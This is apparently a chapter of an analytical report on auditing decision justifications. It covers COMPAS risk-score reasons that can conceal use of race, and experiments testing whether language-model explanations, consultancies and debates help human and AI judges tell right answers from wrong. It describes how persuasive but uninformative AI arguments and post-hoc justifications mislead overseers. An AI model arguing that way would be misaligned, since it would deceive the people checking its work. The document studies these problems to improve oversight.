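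If a case really is close, someone still has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. This matters more because some groups have more close cases than others. In data on arrests for violent crime, Marx and colleagues found that competing models gave conflicting labels to 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white ones. A court that could choose either label whenever models conflict would have far more discretion over black defendants than over white ones, and could give a respectable reason for almost any pattern of choices.

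Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. They call this a built-in appeal, because prisoners get what a successful objection would have achieved without having to find a better model themselves. On the 2019 releases, it reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43% for a typical single model to 28%. The share of reoffenders it missed rose from 17% to 31%, which Singh and Castillo acknowledge is worse for public safety. They think doubt should be settled this way when a decision is punitive, because overestimating the risk harms the person being judged.

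## Comparing justifications across cases

A court that gives its reasons to one defendant at a time can pick a different statistic for each without anyone noticing. Defendants could detect this by comparing the reasons they were given, as could an auditor who collected every case, label and justification. Zhou and Joachims simulated such an audit in a second experiment. The court's reasons often conflicted with its other decisions, but this didn't show whether the court was acting in bad faith.

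### What a single case can't reveal

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a nightclub bouncer to a company that explains its decisions. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour won't admit it, and might blame a customer's white shoes instead. The customer can see that their shoes are white and that they were refused entry, but not whether everyone in white shoes is refused.

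Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a company can always hide its use of a forbidden feature when it explains a single decision. After making the decision, the company finds another model that uses only permitted features and gives the same person the same decision, then explains that model instead. Such a model is easy to find because, when there are two possible decisions, half of all the models that use only permitted features agree with the company about any given person.

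Comparing customers can expose the bouncer, because if someone else gets in wearing white shoes, the shoes were not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they match on every permitted feature but receive different decisions. They searched for such pairs with neural networks trained on the records of 1,000 German bank customers, replacing one customer's age, sex, employment and status as a foreigner with another's. The decision changed in 4.25% of these swaps. At that rate, an auditor needs about 106 swaps for a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair. (The paper gives 160, which is the number for 99.9%.)

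An auditor of a court usually can't submit invented defendants to the risk tool, and two real defendants may differ in ways the records don't show. It is more practical to measure how often the court's reasons conflict with its decisions across all recorded cases.

### Consistency, sufficiency and uniqueness

Zhou and Joachims took their measures, consistency and sufficiency, from *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022). Consistency is high if people who receive the same reason receive the same decision. Sufficiency is high if everyone the reason fits receives the same decision, including people who were given a different reason. If a bouncer turns some customers away for wearing white shoes, letting in another customer who is wearing them lowers the bouncer's sufficiency, whatever reason the bouncer gives for letting that person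 in.

Write *f*(*x*) for the decision in case *x* and *e*(*x*) for the justification. If *x*′ is another case drawn at random, then

consistency = the average over all *x* of Pr(*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*)),

sufficiency = the average over all *x* of Pr(*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*) fits *x*′).

Uniqueness is the share of cases whose justification no other case received.

In an invented example with six defendants, the court found nothing to support "low-risk" for defendant 5 but had to give a reason anyway, so it gave one that supports "high-risk".

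| Defendant | Prior convictions | Charge | Label | Reason given | Same label among people given this reason | Same label among people it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Misdemeanour | Low | No prior convictions | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | None | Felony | Low | No prior convictions | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | None | Felony | High | Felony charge | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | Some | Felony | High | Felony charge | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
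| 5 | Some | Felony | Low | Felony charge | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | Some | Misdemeanour | Low | Misdemeanour charge | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

Averaging the last two columns gives a consistency of 0.78 and a sufficiency of 0.64. Only defendant 6 received a reason that no one else received, so uniqueness is one in six, or 0.17. If the court had given defendant 5 no reason, consistency would have been 1. Sufficiency would still have been below 1, because "no prior convictions" also fits defendant 3, whom the court labelled high-risk.

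These figures count each defendant as a member of their own group, as Zhou and Joachims do. When Dasgupta and colleagues estimate the measures from a sample, they leave the defendant out and give a score of zero if the group has no one else in it. Their method gives 0.50 for both consistency and sufficiency in this example. The difference is large only because there are so few cases.

An auditor learns nothing from a reason that applies to only one person. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly consistent system from one with a consistency of 0.5. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) show that when explanations apply to a region around each case, the number of cases an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of cases in the smallest region. If a reason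 fits one person in 10,000, an auditor with 1,235 cases will usually find nobody else to compare. For images and other data with many features, the regions can be far smaller than that. The COMPAS justifications mostly avoid this problem because they mention at most three facts and usually fit many people.

### The second experiment

In this experiment, the court has to choose one justification for each defendant, and it knows which measures the auditor will use. From the justifications that support the label, it picks the one that, judging by past cases, conflicts with the fewest of its decisions. Zhou and Joachims tried two versions. In the first, the court gives no justification when it can't find one that supports the label, and the measures exclude those defendants. In the second, it must always give one, so it sometimes gives a justification for the opposite label.

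| Decision system | Sufficiency, silence allowed | Sufficiency, forced answers | Consistency, forced answers | Consistency, forced answers, up to three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (COMPAS) | 0.667 | 0.648 | 0.905 | 0.989 |
| Race-sorted | 0.612 | 0.595 | 0.894 | 0.989 |
| Oracle | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.907 | 0.988 |
| Matched random | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.855 | 0.986 |

Every column except the last allows up to two features. The table omits consistency when silence is allowed because it is always 1. Each reason supports only one label, and the court gives it only to people with that label, so two people with the same reason always have the same label, whether the labels are random or correct.

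Forced answers make consistency slightly more informative with two features, as expected, but with three features consistency is about 0.99 for every system. Even the random classifier scores 0.986, although the court gave 204 of its 1,235 defendants a reason that supported the opposite label.

The likely explanation is that consistency doesn't depend on which label a reason supports. If the court gives ten low-risk defendants the same argument for "high-risk" and gives it to nobody else, those ten are perfectly consistent. A third feature allows more groups, so the court can usually separate the defendants whose labels it can't support from everyone else. If all 204 had shared their reasons with large groups of people with the other label, consistency would have been only about 0.67.

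The random control shows that the court could have scored almost as high as 0.989 by assigning the COMPAS labels at random. Without this control, an auditor might have taken the score as a sign that the court was honest and careful.

### The chance level of sufficiency

Sufficiency does separate random labels from the others, but a score of 0.5 is not half as good as a score of 1. Suppose a court labels a share *p* of defendants high-risk at random. Whatever the members of a group have in common, about a share *p* of them will then be high-risk. A high-risk defendant has the same label as a share *p* of the group, and a low-risk defendant has the same label as a share 1 − *p*. Averaging over both kinds of defendant gives an expected sufficiency of

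*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

This is also 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of how mixed the labels in a group are. Dasgupta and colleagues show that sufficiency takes this form when the explanations come from a decision tree, which puts each case in exactly one group.

According to Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked analysis of the same 6,172 people, COMPAS rated 3,421 of them low-risk, 1,607 medium and 1,144 high. If medium counts as high-risk, *p* is 44.6% and the chance level is 0.506. The random classifier's score of 0.493 is close to the chance level, and random variation in a single draw could easily account for the difference.

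Zhou and Joachims note that every system except the random one has a sufficiency above 0.5, meaning that most of the people a reason fits get the same label. But chance would produce roughly 0.5 in the COMPAS study. If a court labelled only 10% of people high-risk, chance would produce 0.82, so a score of 0.85 would be less impressive than 0.67 is in the COMPAS study.

To correct for chance, the tester can use the same method as Cohen's kappa. With *S* for the measured sufficiency and *S*₀ for the chance level, the corrected value is

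(*S* − *S*₀)/(1 − *S*₀).

With silence allowed and up to two features, this gives 0.33 for the original system, 0.32 for the oracle, 0.21 for the race-sorted classifier and −0.03 for the random one. The oracle has a slightly different chance level, 0.504, because it labels 45.5% of people high-risk. With forced answers, the values are 0.29, 0.28, 0.18 and −0.03.

In both versions, the original system and the oracle differ by less than 0.01, while the random classifier is 0.03 away from its expected value of zero. The measure therefore can't distinguish COMPAS, which misclassifies about a third of defendants, from a system that is never wrong. The defence rates had the same weakness, probably for the same reason.

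### Why no score separates bad faith from simplification

Zhou and Joachims call these sufficiency scores "startlingly low". Even for the original system, about a third of the people who fit a typical reason received the opposite label. A court that hides its use of race would produce such conflicts, but so would an honest court that has to summarise complicated decisions in two facts. Zhou and Joachims found no intuitive threshold that an auditor could use to distinguish the two.

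The oracle shows how low a score can be without bad faith. Its labels come only from the recorded outcomes, so the sufficiency of its reasons depends only on how often people in each group reoffend. For example, 29% of people with no prior convictions reoffended. If the court cites "no prior convictions" for a low-risk label, that reason has a sufficiency of about 0.71, because the oracle labels those 29% high-risk. Averaged over all its reasons, the oracle scores 0.665. A score of 0.67 is therefore not evidence of bad faith, because even perfectly accurate labels score no higher when the reasons have to cite such broad groups.

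Dasgupta and colleagues found something similar with a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One of their explanation methods used the model's exact weights to highlight the word that mattered most. Its sufficiency was only 0.71, compared with 0.48 for a method that always highlighted the first word. Both scores are somewhat too low because the estimate assigns zero to explanations that fit only one review. Still, even a method with full access to the model may score well below 1.

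The random classifier provides a floor, which is the score expected by chance. If a system scores near this floor, its labels have almost nothing to do with the facts the court cites. An auditor can calculate the floor just by counting the court's labels. Getting the oracle's score is harder, because the auditor has to run the court's justification method on labels the court never issued. In the workshop version, Zhou and Joachims point out that this requires access to the method or assumptions about how it works. In the later version, they add that such comparisons mainly help the auditor understand the justification method, whereas the auditor wants to know about the decisions.

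Even with both reference points, no cut-off is obvious. The race-sorted classifier scores 0.612, which is closer to the oracle than to chance. An honest court that relied heavily on age, which the method can't include in a justification, might get the same score. A cut-off of 0.64 would separate the race-sorted classifier from the original system in this study, but only someone who had already seen the results would choose it. It would also miss a court that decided one case in twenty by race, since that would probably lower the score by a few points at most.

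As with defence rates, a score above the oracle's doesn't prove quality. A court that labelled everyone with a prior conviction high-risk and everyone else low-risk could score close to 1, although the rule is crude and often wrong.

A cut-off that worked in one county might also fail in another. Dasgupta and colleagues split an income dataset into two populations with different shares of high earners. The explanation method with the highest consistency in the first population did not have the highest in the second. They advise testing an explanation method on a new population before using it there.

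### Justifications built by the auditor

The clearest sign of sorting by race came from justifications that an auditor could build without the court's help. An auditor who suspects that a court is deciding by race can copy the court's template, add race to the features it may cite, and see how much better the new justifications fit the court's labels. Zhou and Joachims did this with up to three features and silence allowed.

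| Decision system | Sufficiency without race | Sufficiency with race | Labels defended without race | Labels defended with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (COMPAS) | 0.671 | 0.687 | 91.6% | 95.3% |
| Race-sorted | 0.617 | 0.923 | 88.3% | 99.4% |
| Oracle | 0.668 | 0.681 | 91.7% | 95.3% |
| Matched random | 0.498 | 0.503 | 83.5% | 89.4% |

The race-sorted classifier's sufficiency rises by about 0.31, while none of the others rises by more than 0.02. Its sufficiency doesn't reach 1 because the classifier also has to match COMPAS's share of high-risk labels. Responsibly lists 51.4% of the people in the data as African-American, but only 44.6% of the labels are high-risk. If the classifier ranks black defendants first, it runs out of high-risk labels and labels about 13% of those defendants low-risk. No statement about race alone can separate them from the black defendants labeled high-risk.

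The controls are more useful here than they were in the search for a threshold. Zhou and Joachims warn that a small rise in the scores is ambiguous, because an extra feature gives any method more groups to choose from. The random classifier shows the size of this effect. The share of its labels that the method can justify rises by six points, but its sufficiency hardly changes. The oracle's sufficiency rises by 0.013 because race is correlated with the recorded outcomes. COMPAS's rises by 0.016, so this comparison gives little sign that its labels are more strongly correlated with race than the outcomes are, though this is limited reassurance because the outcomes are only arrests.

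Adding race also makes the justifications more specific. Uniqueness rises for all four systems, for example from 4.2% to 7.6% for COMPAS. An auditor who kept adding features would eventually have a different reason for each person, one that fitted that person perfectly and nobody else, so a gain in sufficiency counts for less if uniqueness rises sharply too.

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) made a more detailed comparison and did find a racial difference in COMPAS. It trained one model to imitate the COMPAS scores and another of the same type to predict who actually reoffended. Both models add up a separate contribution from each feature, so they can be compared feature by feature. The two agreed closely on prior convictions, but the model of the COMPAS scores gave African-Americans a higher risk than the outcomes warranted and white people a lower one.

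Tan and colleagues checked their approach on a Chicago Police risk score whose inputs were known. Their imitation model gave no weight to the eight recorded features that the police said they did not use, including race and sex. The COMPAS result is harder to interpret because a statistical test suggested that the public data lack important features that COMPAS uses. Some of these may be correlated with race, so the difference doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race itself. The difference also doesn't contradict the small gain in Zhou and Joachims's contrast. Sufficiency can miss a moderate difference in scores that remains after accounting for age and criminal history, because it averages over broad groups and counts only two labels.

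Neither approach uses the reasons that the court gives to defendants. For the race contrast, the auditor needs only the facts of each case, the court's decisions and the past public records. If the court published these, the audit would be just as easy without any reasons. The audit does require defendants' race, so a court that withheld it could not be audited this way, even if it gave every defendant a reason.

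Zhou and Joachims conclude that a right to an explanation may not help much in checking whether a decision system is sound. They would rather have outside observers audit the decisions themselves and the people affected share their cases with each other. Relying on the court's explanations would let the court control its own defence.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg are more pessimistic about what outsiders can achieve. They argue that users who pool their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that a third-party auditor needs greater access to the model, perhaps including its training data. They also argue that explanations must agree with decisions to be trusted, but that agreement isn't enough. This fits Zhou and Joachims's result, in which their method achieved perfect consistency for random labels. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg are asking whether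 the explanations match the model. An auditor who only wants to know whether a court's labels follow race doesn't have to trust any explanation, but does have to suspect race already and have it on record.

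## Testing arguments written by language models on human and AI judges

Every justification in the COMPAS study used the same sentence with different facts, so a program could check whether it met the requirements. A language model can argue for almost any answer in its own words, and no program can list everything that an acceptable argument must contain. Researchers therefore test such arguments on a judge, who can be a person or another model. An answer counts as defended if the judge accepts the answer after reading the argument.

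Under this definition, a defence rate depends on both the arguer and the judge. An argument about electromagnetism may convince a school-leaver but not a physicist, so a result for one kind of judge may not hold for another.

### The assigned-answer design

The simplest version of the test tells a model which answer to defend, without regard to whether it is right:

1. Collect questions whose answers competent people don't dispute.
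2. For each question, toss a coin to decide whether the model must defend the right answer or a wrong one.
3. Show the model's argument to a judge and record whether the judge accepts the answer.
4. Subtract the share of wrong answers that judges accept from the share of right answers that they accept.

Because a coin flip assigns the answers, they are like the decisions of a random classifier that is right half the time. The right answers are a random sample of the oracle's decisions, and the wrong ones are a random sample of the inverted oracle's. One experiment therefore estimates all three defence rates. If judges accept 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, the oracle's rate is 80%, the inverted oracle's is 60% and the random classifier's is 70%. The discriminating power is 20 percentage points, and the likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33.

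Many studies report only how often the judges were correct, but the tester can convert this figure. Write *a* for the share of right answers that judges accept and *b* for the share of wrong ones. A judge is correct when accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so if half of the answers are right,

accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*), and therefore *a* − *b* = 2 × accuracy − 1.

An accuracy of 60% means a discriminating power of 20 points.

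In the COMPAS study, the program could search for a justification of each label separately, but a judge who has read the argument for one answer can't assess the argument for the other independently. The tester therefore needs different judges for the two arguments, and can call a question two-sided if most judges accept whichever answer they see defended.

Judges also rely on their own knowledge. Someone who knew every answer would accept all the right ones and none of the wrong ones, even if the arguments were gibberish. The tester therefore needs a baseline, which can be either the judgments of a group that sees the answers without the arguments, or the judges' own opinions before they read anything. Only the change from this baseline is due to the arguments.

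### Explanations of exam answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted judges who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates. They showed each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

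The wrong answers were R1's own mistakes, which makes them more realistic than errors assigned at random. But the right and wrong answers belong to different problems, so some of the difference in acceptance could come from differences between the problems.

Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only R1's answer. A second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth read an argument for the answer, which another model had written afterwards. The fifth read an explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

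Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and its recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. By the formula above, the share of wrong answers they accepted is recall + 1 − 2 × accuracy.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 points |
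| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The paper also lists the acceptance rates directly. They differ from these by at most about 1.5 points.

Palod and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are informative, although the paper calls them "persuasive but not informative". Compared with the answer alone, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5, and the trace raised them by 15 and 2. An uninformative explanation would have raised both equally. The full trace also improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided explanation did, although the paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation improved it. The paper's measure of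 false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest (47.3%) for people who saw no explanation.

However, the study is too small to show that any of the explanations helped. Each group made about 200 judgments. Even if they were all independent, the trace group's 13-point lead over the answer-only group would have a standard error of almost 10 points, so it could easily be luck. A tester would need about 1,500 judgments per group, or nearly 190 people judging eight problems each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement.

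If the figures are roughly right, people who read the trace accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group and about as many wrong ones. People who read the two-sided explanation accepted only slightly more right answers than the answer-only group, but fewer wrong ones. The two-sided explanation is therefore the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

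Asking people which explanations they like cannot replace this test. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written the argument afterward. They said the same of the reasoning trace in only 56.5% of cases.

### Explanations that helped people catch errors

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found much stronger evidence that an explanation can be informative. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions like those in the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of them correctly. The students were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw ChatGPT-5's answers with a different kind of support.

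| Support | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations made people more likely to follow it when it was right and more likely to correct it when it was wrong. Students who read them were the only group that was right more often than the AI.

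Recovery is stricter than rejection, because a student who rejected the AI's wrong answer but chose another wrong one had not recovered. Students who read the AI's explanations therefore accepted at most 52.5% of its wrong answers, so the discriminating power was at least 36.7 points. For students who saw only the answer, it could be anywhere from −10 to 62.5 points based on the published figures, so the improvement in discriminating power can't be calculated, although accuracy clearly improved, by 24 points.

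The evidence on recovery is weaker than that on accuracy. All the students saw the same ten questions, so the recovery rates depend on only four mistakes. If one of the four explanations contained an obvious slip, it alone could account for much of the gain. Cohen and colleagues also give the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, presumably a copying error. Even in the best group, students corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

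### Arguments about common sense

A supporting argument can also make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions from Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, two tests of everyday common sense. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. Five people then rated the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, five after reading the argument against it, and five after reading both. An earlier study had collected ratings of the same answers without arguments.

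| Test | What people read | Mean rating of right answers | Mean rating of wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | No argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Social IQA | Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Social IQA | Arguments for and against | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |
| CommonsenseQA | No argument | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| CommonsenseQA | Argument for | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| CommonsenseQA | Arguments for and against | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

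Arguments for the wrong answers made those answers seem more plausible, but, surprisingly, arguments for the right answers made them seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for an obvious answer, so when someone does, they take it as a hint that the answer is at most plausible and lower their rating.

The arguments worked much like the selected statistics in the COMPAS study. They added no evidence but drew attention to circumstances in which an answer would be true. For example, a dropped glass seems unlikely to bounce until someone mentions a trampoline.

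Seventeen language models rated the same answers, and supporting arguments raised their ratings of both right and wrong answers, but raised those of wrong answers more. Among the OpenAI models, wrong answers gained about one point on both tests, while right answers gained about a quarter of a point. Right answers gained less partly because they started near the top of the scale and had less room to rise. People's ratings of right answers fell, however, and a tester who replaced human judges with models would have missed this.

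### One adviser or two

Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do often compare consultancy with debate. In a consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. If the consultant's assigned answer is right half the time, a consultancy is an assigned-answer test in which the judge has a conversation with the model instead of reading a single argument.

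Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters, and had sources it could cite. Before each session and again after three rounds, the judges said whether they thought the claim was true.

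The correlation between the judges' final answers and the truth was 0.20 after consultancies and 0.41 after debates. When half of the answers are right, this correlation nearly equals the discriminating power. The published results also allow a comparison with the judges' opinions before the session. In the table, judges "accept" an answer before the session if they already believe it.

| | Before | After |
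|---|---|---|
| Consultancy: right answers accepted | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultancy: wrong answers accepted | 39.1% | 62.6% |
| Consultancy: difference | 22.8 points | 21.3 points |
| Debate: right answers accepted | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate: wrong answers accepted | 36.8% | 29.9% |
| Debate: difference | 26.4 points | 40.2 points |

These consultants were "persuasive but not informative". Their arguments raised judges' acceptance of right answers by 22 points and of wrong answers by about 23. A tester who looked only at the judges' final answers would have credited the arguments with 21 points of discriminating power, but the judges already had all of it before they read the arguments. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

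Debate added almost 14 points to the difference. Judges with mainstream views gained the most from debate over consultancy, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer often talked them out of correct beliefs. Their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancies and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debates. Sceptical judges improved with both formats, and Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

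Consultancy with assigned answers is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time. In practice, a model usually defends the answer it would have given anyway, and people know that it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation, which researchers call open consultancy. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so a judge could reach 75% accuracy by always agreeing.

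In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. All of them could question GPT-3.5 at length, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments had an accuracy of 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant difference. Neither group beat GPT-3.5's own accuracy of 75%. The people who had read both sides did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

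Their second study gave people far more opportunity to catch mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's argument for its own answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Afterward, they were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since finding support for any one of the AI's claims may have made its conclusion seem more likely. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, but they were no more accurate (73%) than the rest (74%). Ten people who worked without AI also reached 73%.

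*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of organs. Each person judged one question, before and after reading a debate or talking to a consultant with an assigned answer.

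Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, probably by chance, so some improvement was likely anyway. Comparing how many people changed their minds in each direction is fairer. After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and only 11% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. Consultants changed more minds than debates did, but people who had been wrong were no more likely to switch (41%) than people who had been right (44%).

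Debate had mixed effects on AI judges weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite statistically significant, and it fell about as much after consultancies. Gemma-3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. A tester can't assume that a weaker AI judge will respond to arguments as people or other AI judges do.

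### Assigned errors and genuine mistakes

An assigned-answer test is meant to predict how convincing a model will be when it is wrong. But a model that has to defend an answer it would never have given may argue differently from one defending its own mistake. If it argues less well, judges will reject more wrong answers in the test than in real use, and the measured discriminating power will be too high.

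Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied how a model's own opinion affects its arguments. They asked four models to take sides on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and kept the 145 questions on which each model gave a stable answer across different wordings. The models then debated each other, sometimes for the side they had chosen and sometimes against it. All four won more often when defending their own opinion.

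This could mean that the models argued better for what they believed, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. In debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for it. If its opinions resembled the debaters', it would have favoured the side they believed even if the arguments were equally good. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 read arguments that a single model had written for both sides, and rated the ones against that model's opinion as clearer and more relevant. In that comparison at least, the models did not seem to write worse arguments for opinions they didn't share.

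Lawyers reached the opposite conclusion about legal arguments. *CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) gave AI research tools the facts of American appeal cases and had them write the court's reasoning. Experienced lawyers and paralegals scored the results from 0 to 4. GPT-4o Deep Research scored 3.08 for the validity of its arguments when it argued for the side that had won, and 2.25 when it argued for the side that had lost. Its scores for citing relevant cases also fell from 3.33 to 2.42.

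Factors other than the model's willingness to argue explain some of this gap. The losing side may have had the weaker case. The tool could also search the internet, where it might find the court's reasoning for the winning side. In another condition, Han and colleagues removed the most important fact from each case and told the tool to defend the winning side without using the court's approach. Its validity score was 2.65, about halfway between the other two, so help from the published opinion may explain part of the difference. The sample may also be small. The paper mentions 50 arguments for the losing side, but the published percentages and averages are what 12 arguments would give.

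Neither study shows how much assigned errors differ from genuine ones, because the first has no right answers and the second doesn't include any genuine mistakes. A tester can measure the difference by asking the model each question before assigning it an answer, which sorts the arguments into four kinds.

| | Model defends the answer it gave | Model defends the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answered correctly | Right answer | Wrong answer, assigned |
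| Questions it answered wrongly | Wrong answer, genuine mistake | Right answer, assigned |

If the model answers 90% of the questions correctly, about nine in ten of the wrong answers in an ordinary assigned-answer test will be ones that the model would not have given. The only wrong answers its users will see are those it gives itself. The tester should therefore report separately how often judges accept those, and may need to add questions that the model gets wrong to have enough of them.

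Even then, judges might accept genuine mistakes more often because the questions are harder, not because the arguments are better. To separate these explanations, the tester can have a second model that knows the right answer defend the same mistakes. If judges accept both models' arguments equally often, assigned errors are a fair substitute for genuine ones on those questions. This comparison needs two models of similar writing ability. It also doesn't measure whether an argument is faithful, since a model can defend its own answer with reasons that played no part in producing it.

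### Why the results conflict

The task accounts for some of the disagreement. Before their law-school experiment, Cohen and colleagues ran a similar one in which people had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and explanations did not help. Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 16.2% of its mistakes, while those who saw another model's probabilities for each option recovered from 37.5%, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. In a separate experiment with 27 students, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

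A law-school logic question contains all its premises, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. But a reader checking a description of a visual pattern has to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues give a similar reason, but they also note that the experiments used different models and explanations of different quality, so the task may not be the whole cause.

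People who already know the answer have little to gain from an argument and may lose confidence in their answer, as the ratings of common-sense answers suggest. The same may be true of the AI judges in the 2026 experiment, several of which were right about 85% of the time before the debate. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The exam study fits this idea. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the reasoning trace. Among those who said they knew the solution at once, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and no higher with any explanation. Some of these subgroups were very small, though.

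In both debate studies, consultants argued to non-expert judges without improving their accuracy, so a judge's lack of knowledge isn't enough to make an argument useful. The judges had little chance to discover what a consultant had left out, whereas an opponent in a debate has a reason to point it out. This probably explains why adding an opponent reduced the acceptance of wrong answers in the exam study and improved judgments about COVID-19 claims.

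Presenting both sides can also make people doubt correct answers. On the common-sense questions, people who read arguments for and against an answer distinguished right from wrong less well than people who read nothing. Such doubt reduces accuracy more when the AI is right more often. In the exam study, where half of the answers were wrong, people were equally accurate with the reasoning trace and with the two-sided explanation (60.4%). If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, their accuracy would be 73% with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. People would probably accept more answers of both kinds from an AI they knew to be this reliable, so a tester choosing between the two formats should also run the test at the error rate that users will face.

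## Changing a method that fails, and what a pass does not show

If a method produces justifications for wrong decisions almost as often as for correct ones, its designers can make it stricter, make it disclose more, or make it answer objections. Each change has a drawback, usually that some people no longer receive a reason. The designers should also test every new version on fresh cases, because after enough attempts on the same cases one version will pass by luck.

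### Correcting for the number of tests

Correcting for repeated testing would remove only the cases where a defendant has reasons for both labels by chance, and it could leave some defendants with no reason for either label.

The person who receives the reason usually can't tell how large the correction should be. A defendant who knew that the court could combine up to two of six features could work out that it had 21 groups to choose from. With 20 features it would have 210, but the reason given to the defendant would look the same. The court might also have tried several templates. Only someone who can inspect the search, such as a regulator, can enforce the correction.

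### Fixing the rule for choosing a reason

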